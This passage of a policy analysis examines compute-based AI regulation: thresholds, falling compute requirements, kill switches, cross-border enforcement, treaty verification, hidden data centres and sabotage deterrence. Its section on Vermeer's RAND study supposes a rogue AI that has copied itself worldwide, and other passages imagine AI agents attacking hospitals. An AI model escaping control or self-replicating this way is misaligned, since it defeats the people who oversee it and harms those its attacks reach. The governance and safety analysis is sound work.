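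The largest site's share of the world's computing power has also not grown much. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The world's total stock has grown at about the same rate since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI's page about the site gives 1.1 million. Either figure would be only 2 or 3 per cent of the world total by the end of 2026.

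The companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's supply. Licensing only frontier developers would therefore probably leave out more than half of AI computing, though much of the rest is used for tasks that few people would want to license, such as choosing which posts and adverts to show.

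Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined seem to have less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

These shares can make a rule look more complete than it is. The 29 per cent of chips outside the five big companies is equivalent to about 5.8 million H100s, enough for 58 clusters of 100,000. Those chips are spread across many owners, so few of them could assemble such a cluster. But Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that enough untracked chips could defeat a limit even if they were a small share of the total. The ownership figures also leave out smuggled chips and do not show which country a chip is in, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

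### How quickly the computing needed for an ability falls

Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year they can match an older model with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a fixed level of ability had fallen by a factor of three each year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same central figure in 2025. More recent estimates are mostly higher, including those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the second of which is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Epoch AI collected the estimates and added its own best guess.

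| Estimate | Computing needed falls each year by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, forecast for the following year | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

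The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and draw a line through them. With few models, this can give absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computing. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold fall every month, or a 244-million-fold fall in a year. MIRI's figures also depend heavily on how it combined the lines for different levels of ability. Taking the median gave a factor of 16, and a weighted average gave about 60.

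The other method fits a statistical model to many AI systems at once. One paper that used this method assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms and data at any time, which is untrue. Whitfill argued that the assumption could make the paper's estimate much too high or too low.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, also complicates the figures. DistilBERT, an early small model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with only 3 per cent of the training computing, but that 3 per cent leaves out the computing used to train the larger model. A licensing authority using Anthony Aguirre's method of counting would include it, so some of the measured fall in computing would not help a developer get below a threshold.

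*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it estimated, mostly between 2017 and 2023, to the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If that pattern holds, the headline figures overstate how much a developer with little computing power gains from new methods. However, the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large.

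A factor of three is therefore a cautious assumption, and ten is quite plausible. I would not design a law that depends on either figure staying constant for three years.

### What a fixed threshold misses

If the computing needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years:

computing needed = computing needed today ÷ r<sup>t</sup>

If the computing an ability requires falls threefold each year, an ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will need 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in three years. The table compares this with other rates, again assuming that an H100 achieves 40 per cent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

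| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Time until the requirement drops below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | Never |
| Twofold | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,070 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 | 1 year |

At the threefold rate, the training run needed for the ability would fall below a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP almost at once, and below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in just over two years. The new American rule on remote access would weaken too, because a customer renting 758 H100s, just below the limit, would need more than ten years for the run if it started today but less than five months if it started three years from now. The low end of the tenfold row is less reliable, because 29 chips might not have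 enough memory to train the model.

Some gains in ability, such as those from reasoning for longer before answering, don't add to the total computing used in training. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used in its original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Someone could therefore use less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to considerably change a published model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train.

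*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the measure by distinguishing general progress from evasion. A developer who uses less computing with the same methods gets a weaker and probably safer model. Regulators could respond to general progress by lowering the threshold. But 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a threshold that low would cover many small companies and some universities.

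A fixed threshold would still catch the most capable models, because the computing used to train them has grown about fivefold a year. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Older abilities will eventually take less computing than the threshold to reach, and whether they still matter by then depends on the danger. Defenders with newer models may already have fixed the software flaws that an older model could exploit, but they would find it much harder to make a population immune to a new disease.

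### The chips needed to run one copy

Memory usually determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a finished model, because together the chips have to hold all its weights. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 19.5 H100s.

In practice the number of chips is 32, the smallest that provides enough memory and lets the software divide the model evenly among them. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. Nvidia's instructions call for 32 H200s or 16 of its newer chips, though *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes a working copy on 16 H200s.

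Kimi K3.1 Pro has since become the leading open-weight model, and probably needs similar hardware if it is about the same size. Thirty-two H100s have less than a third of the computing power that would require a licence under ControlAI's proposal, and their servers draw about 41 kilowatts, far below Britain's 1-megawatt threshold. None of the hardware thresholds compared earlier would cover them. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, about the size that SB 1047 would have covered, could run roughly 3,100 copies of such a model.

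Running a model of a given ability is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. It attributes the fall to competition, better chips and better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A regulator who counted only operations per second would underestimate how many agents the same chips could run.

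Barnett, like Sastry and colleagues, favours acting at the training stage. Deleting a dangerous model afterwards might not be enough, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody can reliably prove to another government that every copy is gone. Barnett works at MIRI, which holds that AI could cause human extinction, but the argument about copies does not depend on that view.

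### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models trail the best closed models by an average of three months on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the same figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026.

Suppose American developers first built models with a dangerous ability on 1 January and the government immediately restricted them. If the lag were average, anyone with a few dozen suitable chips could have a similar model by about 1 April, so the restriction would have delayed wide availability by three months.

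The delay might be longer for the abilities that worry governments most. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, which would move the date to July or August. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private results may be a better guide to real ability, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

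The lag might change under a strict rule. Some open-weight developers improve their models by distilling closed ones, so they might slow down if the closed models disappeared. More importantly, the leading open-weight models are also trained on large clusters. A rule that covered training in both China and the United States could delay both kinds of model, while an American rule alone would leave Moonshot free to continue.

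### Training over the internet

Developers may be able to train large models without a large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between a big company splitting a training run among several of its own data centres and a community pooling smaller machines over the internet.

Decentralized training by a company would be fairly easy to regulate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would still be enormous and belong to a known company, but a rule would have to add together the computing at all the sites.

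Pooling machines over the internet is harder because home connections are slow. With ordinary methods and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Researchers have reduced the problem by making the machines exchange updates less often and in compressed form, though this reduces performance somewhat. Results from small trials suggest that a network of 10,000 participants might need about six times as much computing as a single site to produce an equally good model.

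One of the largest completed runs, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The machines typically ran separately for 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. By December 2025, the largest runs of this kind had reached between 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the computing used to train the leading models.

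They had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the organisers would struggle to find enough chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate the limits:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at its peak.
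- The Bitcoin network has equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

The first would be well short of today's largest run, and the second would exceed it. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI network would need to offer a similar reward. Epoch AI's conclusion that these projects will probably not reach the frontier this decade seems reasonable, but a regulator should also consider that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. The largest active network in December 2025 could perform 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. At that speed, a run of 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take 48 days, or about nine and a half months if the network were six times less efficient. Internet training could therefore reproduce today's leading abilities within a few years while remaining far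 behind the newest models.

### Vermeer's three last resorts

Closing the large sites would not stop a dangerous system that had already copied itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by the RAND Corporation, Vermeer (2025) considers what a government could do then, assuming an imminent and catastrophic threat. The study covers only technical measures that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone. It examines three and finds serious problems with each.

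A government could release a specialised AI system to fight a rogue one. *How to kill a rogue AI* describes self-modifying programs, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", that would spread through computer networks. They might deprive the rogue system of computing power, but they would also take it from everyone else. A program capable enough to defeat the rogue system could be just as hard to control.

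Officials could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the protocols that pass traffic between networks. The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown might be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's account of the study. Egypt and Iran each left some connections working when they cut off their own country. A worldwide attempt would do enormous economic damage, and copies of the system could keep running on disconnected machines.

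A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a very large area. In 1962 an American test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii. The effects on any particular computer would be hard to predict, and Barnett notes that some data centres have shielding. The pulse could also disable power grids and hospitals, and another nuclear state might retaliate, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

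Officials might also lose time identifying the attacker. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to establish who was responsible before they could decide on an international response.

Vermeer's study is preliminary and covers an extreme case. A government would have many better options against a system running on a few known machines. But the study gives a strong reason to stop a dangerous model before it spreads, when an order to one developer might be enough.

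### How much time a limit could buy

Supporters of limits on computing can accept most of these leaks. The newest and most capable models still need very large sites, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Controlling those sites could delay the most dangerous abilities, even if it could not prevent them for ever.

The length of the delay depends on who is trying to catch up. An organisation with a fixed budget might be able to afford only a thousandth of the computing used in a frontier run. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.49-fold a year. If better methods also cut the computing needed to a third each year, the organisation's effective computing grows about 4.5-fold a year, and it could match today's frontier in 4.6 years. If they cut it to a tenth each year, catching up would take 2.6 years. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable software,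 prepare for biological attacks or find out how to make the models safer.

Controlling large sites might also slow the fall in computing requirements. A review by researchers at the University of Chicago, published by Epoch AI, found that the biggest advances in algorithms had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. Barnett is less hopeful, arguing that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. Models that can do AI research are a particular problem for any limit on training, since they could improve algorithms using only the computing needed to run them.

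The estimate of 2.6 to 4.6 years also assumes that the rule covers every large site. If it covers only sites in one country, a foreign developer with its own large cluster could catch up in months.

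## Enforcing rules on computing in more than one country

The British government rejected a kill switch in September 2026 largely because a British law would not bind other countries. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC.

Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who worries a great deal about AI, thinks one country's switch would do little about systems built in the United States. Kokotajlo would still rather have switches than not, but wants British politicians to concentrate on persuading Washington to slow AI development, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* goes further,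 arguing that a kill switch can work only if countries agree on when and how to use it.

### What a British switch could stop

The British government is right that it could not switch off training done abroad. A frontier training run in Indiana, for example, uses no British machines. Britain's own hardware is less powerful. Isambard-AI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about 17 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

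A kill switch would be more effective against a model serving users from a British data centre. But an order to the data centre would stop only the copies running there, and the developer could send the same users' requests to a data centre in another country. To protect British users, the minister would have to give the order to the developer, as the revised Lords amendment would have allowed. That could still be worth doing, because a British hospital with a malfunctioning AI agent benefits from a stop even if the same model keeps running in Ohio.

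The government's argument is weakest when an attack comes from servers in Britain. Suppose an AI agent on rented machines in Slough is breaking into the computers of French hospitals. A British order could shut those machines down even if the developer was based abroad, and France could not easily do it alone. The agent might have copies elsewhere, but police already accept partial results like this. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took down 34 servers in eight countries that belonged to LockBit, a ransomware group. LockBit was back online within a week, though much weakened.

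| Where the AI system is | What a British order could do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Training abroad | Nothing directly | The whole run |
| Serving British users from abroad | Make the developer or network companies block access | Use in other countries, and by Britons who get round the block |
| Serving from a British data centre | Stop the copies there | Copies at other sites, which could take over the same users |
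| Attacking from British servers | Stop those machines, wherever the victims are | Any copies abroad |
| Attacking Britain from abroad | Disconnect the victims' systems | The attack, until a foreign company or government acts |

An order would help only if somebody noticed the attack in time. Critics quoted by Arab48 point out that some attacks by AI agents went undiscovered for months, until the break-ins were mostly over. That is a good argument for better monitoring, and it applies equally to a switch in the United States.

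Ministers have not been entirely consistent about this either. A week before they rejected the switch, they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). They then said that restricting access at home would not prevent misuse elsewhere.

### How a state can reach beyond its borders

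A state can influence computing abroad if foreign companies need something from it. The United States has by far the most to withhold, because so much of the world's AI runs on chips made with American technology. Britain has a little influence through Arm, the Cambridge chip designer. In 2022 Arm decided not to offer some of its most powerful server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected the American and British governments to refuse the export licences. But those designs are for general-purpose processors, so withholding them would not stop anyone from making AI chips.

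A government can also make access to its market conditional on following its rules, as the EU does, though this has little effect on models that a developer keeps for internal use. Such conditions can delay useful products. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

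The remaining method is to put legal duties directly on foreign companies. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply to any data-centre operator that delivers its service in the UK, wherever the operator is based, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The most serious breaches could bring a fine of £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

Such a fine may be hard to collect abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator that would also oversee data centres under the bill, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under a different law. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. The leading AI developers would find it harder to ignore a British fine because OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, although its owner is American.

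### Britain's clause of October 2026

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the bill. The amendment was meant to help officials understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as giving officials wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with penalties for refusing. If a British energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" and fall under the bill. Smith also complains that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it.

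Miller, by contrast, thinks the clause is too narrow. It lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, so it would not cover incidents caused by an agent that nobody had been overseeing. Companies would not have to report near misses. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her with one.

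Smith and Miller could both be right, since a clause can cover companies worldwide and still apply only after one kind of incident. Either way, the clause is mainly a power to find out what went wrong. To stop a model, a minister would have to persuade the developer or try the bill's separate power to give national security directions. According to the Mondaq briefing, those directions would override other legal requirements.

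The bill was not yet law at the end of November, though the Lords had added the AI provision and MPs had debated it. On 30 November, after a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that seemed to involve AI tools, the government still planned to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Ministers also wanted to amend it further to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

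### American data centres in other countries

A data centre abroad can be subject to two governments. Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, is an example. The Emirati company G42 is building it, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate it, and its Nvidia chips need US export licences. The Emirati government could send police to the building or order its power to be cut off. American officials could not enter without permission, but they could order OpenAI and Oracle to stop work, or refuse licences for more chips.

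In practice, either government could shut down the site. That is reassuring if the main danger is a rogue AI system, but much less so for a hospital or ministry that relies on the site and fears a political dispute could cut it off.

Governments have some reason for this fear. In July 2025 Microsoft suddenly suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Neither India nor the United States had ordered the suspension. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The US order to Anthropic in June 2026 had a similar effect on a larger scale by cutting off British and Canadian users whose governments had no say.

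ITPro quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, as saying that dependence on foreign technology gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. In a survey by Proton, a Swiss provider of email and storage, 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to services. Both companies benefit from this worry because they compete with American ones, but the Nayara case shows that the risk is real.

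Microsoft promised European governments in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland. The backup may be the more useful promise, because customers can lose access long before a court rules, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

The United States worries that a host country might refuse to let a site shut down. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, and a host country could similarly forbid local staff from obeying a foreign shutdown order. Governments could avoid many of these conflicts by agreeing before construction on who may order a shutdown, what evidence is required, and who decides when the site restarts.

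### What draft agreements would require

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written a complete treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members would promise not to build superintelligence by any means. They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent it in countries outside the treaty. That goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because MIRI thinks even a single failure anywhere would be unacceptable.

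The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require members to declare runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared site, where inspectors could monitor its use. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and almost five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Researchers could therefore still use a cluster just below the limit, but secretly training a banned model on it would take too long to be practical, at least with the methods that existed in 2025.

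The largest known training run used about 500 times as much computing as the draft treaty would allow. People could still use existing models, but anyone with the 32 H100s needed to run Kimi K3 would have to keep them at a monitored site. The draft would also ban some research, including work on training methods that inspectors could not detect. The research ban would be very hard to enforce, because researchers don't need chips until they test their ideas. For serious violations, the draft allows sabotage and, as a last resort, military action against the facilities.

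Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a less demanding arrangement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and stop outsiders from undercutting these rules. They could stop outsiders mainly through export controls, since nearly all the countries that make advanced chips and chip-making machines are American allies. The arrangement could begin without China's agreement, but China could continue training models on its own chips.

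The name of O'Keefe's proposal, Chips for Peace, recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. That example should make the proposal's supporters careful about what they share. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Giving other countries access to a model that the supplier runs would be safer than giving them chips or weights, though it would leave them more dependent on the supplier.

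Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes that the United States, China and any other country that makes advanced chips first set up an international agency, which would also receive the hardware's reports on its use. Countries that joined could get technical help with managing their AI systems, while those that stayed out would face export controls. The agency could also lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved, which would deal with the main weakness of a fixed threshold. It is doubtful whether China or the United States would let an agency tighten a limit without a new treaty.

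### Checking a declared data centre

After a country declares its chips, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights held in its memory. The developer gives inspectors a full account of its training runs, and the inspectors check a random sample of chips to see whether the saved records fit that account. They can also repeat a small part of the training to check that it produces the weights the developer claims.

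The sample can be surprisingly small. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run and inspectors check k chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Checking the records on 300 chips would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. But this assumes that the owner cannot alter the records or hide some of the chips, and no commercial AI chip has yet been shown to keep such records safe from its owner.

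*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, recommends six verification methods that would not all fail together. One relies on security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The study concludes that states could eventually verify rules for large-scale AI, but engineers must still build much of the equipment and others must try to break it.

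*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study by Harack and colleagues, found that countries could plausibly verify several kinds of agreement, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and about trust between governments. Neither study tested a complete system on a working data centre, so they are evidence that verification is worth developing, but much weaker evidence that a treaty could rely on it now.

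| Proposal | What members declare | Who checks, and how | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Clusters above 16 H100s and training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | An international body, through monitoring and inspections | Pressure at first, then sabotage or force in the last resort |
| *Chips for Peace* | Whatever each member's law requires of frontier developers | Mainly national regulators | Loss of access to chips and other benefits |
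| *Keep the Future Human* | Computing used for training and running models | National and international agencies, using reports from the hardware | National penalties; export controls for countries outside |
| RAND and Oxford studies | Large data centres and their work | Chip features, monitoring devices, inspectors and staff | Left to the agreement |

### Finding a site that nobody has declared

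A government that wanted to cheat might build a secret data centre, or hide chips in a closed room at a declared one. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors compare the plans of a declared building with the building itself, and put cameras in areas that are supposed to contain no chips.

Satellites already help Epoch AI find ordinary data centres, and they are the obvious way to look for a separate site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared images, which show a site's heat, as especially promising. But factories also produce heat, and a data centre that releases its heat into a river or sits beside a steelworks may not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cautions that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish data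 centres from other underground structures.

Power records can narrow the search for large AI data centres. The 2025 study estimates that only about 500 data centres in the world have more than 10 megawatts of power capacity, while 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. However, a government could power a secret site off the grid, for example with reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity.

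The power needed to train a model of a given ability is also falling. Chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so three years from now the work of those 100,000 H100s might take 32 megawatts. If better algorithms also cut the computing needed by two-thirds each year, a site of about 1.2 megawatts could by then train a model as capable as today's in the same time. Monitoring for very large power users would then detect sites training the most advanced models but miss those training models that match today's.

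Sales records have the advantage of starting before chips disappear. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in its production figures to the company that owns them. It estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in three days, but the missing chips are almost certainly spread among many owners. The method is weaker for Chinese chips, because foreign inspectors would need factory access to know how many had been made.

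People may be the best source of information about secret sites, because a large one needs builders, engineers, guards and researchers, any of whom might talk. The 2025 study rates this kind of intelligence as highly feasible within a year. But it is easiest to collect in open countries, so an agreement may look one-sided to the government with more leaks.

*How to Catch a GPU* rates detection methods separately for sites with the equivalent of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. It describes sites of the largest size as difficult to conceal, but cannot rule out that some are hidden. Nobody seems to have tested a search on hidden data centres whose locations were already known, so any percentage given for the chance of detection is a guess. The following table shows what different guesses imply. It assumes that satellites, power records and informants each have the same chance of revealing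 a site within a year, and that if one fails, the others are no more likely to fail.

| H100s | Power | Time for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Assumed chance for each method | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 29 days | 50% | 88% |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 290 days | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 8 years | 10% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 79 years | 2% | 6% |

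The real odds would probably be worse, because a government that hid a site well would try to defeat all three methods at once. The largest site could also finish its run in a month, long before a year-long search ended. The best time to look is during construction, which takes much longer than the run. Western governments revealed Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, about two years before it began enriching uranium.

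### Why either side might cheat

Suppose the United States and China both agree to limit training. Each would be safer than in an unrestricted race, but each might be tempted to keep training in secret while the other obeyed. Each would also worry about being the only one to obey. If a government would gain G from cheating successfully and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p, it does better to comply when:

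p × L > (1 − p) × G

At an 88 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty could be much smaller than the gain. At 27 per cent it would have to be 2.7 times as large, and at 6 per cent about 16 times. Trade sanctions alone therefore cannot make up for poor detection if a government believes that superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage, because no ordinary penalty would be large enough.

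Governments would gain little or nothing by cheating on a treaty if they thought superintelligence would endanger whoever built it. Each side would mainly need reassurance that the other understood the danger too. MIRI's case for a treaty depends heavily on this belief. According to Arab48, President Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity and sees AI as a great economic opportunity. That will make it hard to negotiate a treaty with him based on fear of extinction.

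The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so an equal limit on each country's total would require it to give up far more. A limit that preserved the present ratio would be unacceptable to China because it would preserve the American lead. Limiting the size of individual training runs, as MIRI's draft does, avoids part of this dispute, but both governments would still have to let a rival's inspectors into buildings that contain valuable model weights and possibly military work.

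### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose relying on threats instead. They argue that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed close to dominating the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

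A state would begin by spying on a rival's AI projects. It could then secretly damage a training run through a cyberattack, attack the power supply or cooling more openly, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large AI data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The main attraction of the threat is that it doesn't depend on inspectors or trust.

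Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questioned the nuclear comparison soon after the proposal was published. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, but sabotage would have to come before the rival had attacked anyone, based on intelligence about how capable an unfinished model might become. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the proposal needed clearer limits and earlier warning, because a state that waited until AI was rapidly improving itself might act too late.

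I think the most serious problem is visibility, because a state cannot sabotage a data centre it has not found. The proposal therefore needs much the same detection as a treaty, but without the inspections that would make detection easier. Sabotage may also delay a developer only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer with copies of its model weights saved at another site could recover even faster.

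Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that a state needs only to make a rival's project slow and unreliable, and that frontier training still uses sites too large to hide. That is fair for now. But attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear power, and nobody can be confident that the conflict would end there. Sites abroad may be easier targets. Abu Dhabi, for example, is a short missile flight from Iran. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to hurt their rivals.

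### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit computing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported that month.

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to a December column by Catherine Thorbecke. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Such an agreement would extend a promise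 of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

None of this establishes what either country must declare, who would check it or what would happen to a violator. Britain wants to fill some of the gap when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* lists Prime Minister Andy Burnham's four aims, which include prompt reporting of incidents and checks on developers by independent experts, but no limit on chips or training.

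The incident channel could be useful much sooner. If an AI agent on servers in Virginia attacked Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials could not switch it off, but they could use the channel to tell American officials which machines to look for. American officials could then ask the data centre's operator to shut those machines down. Neither country would have to accept inspections or slow its AI development.
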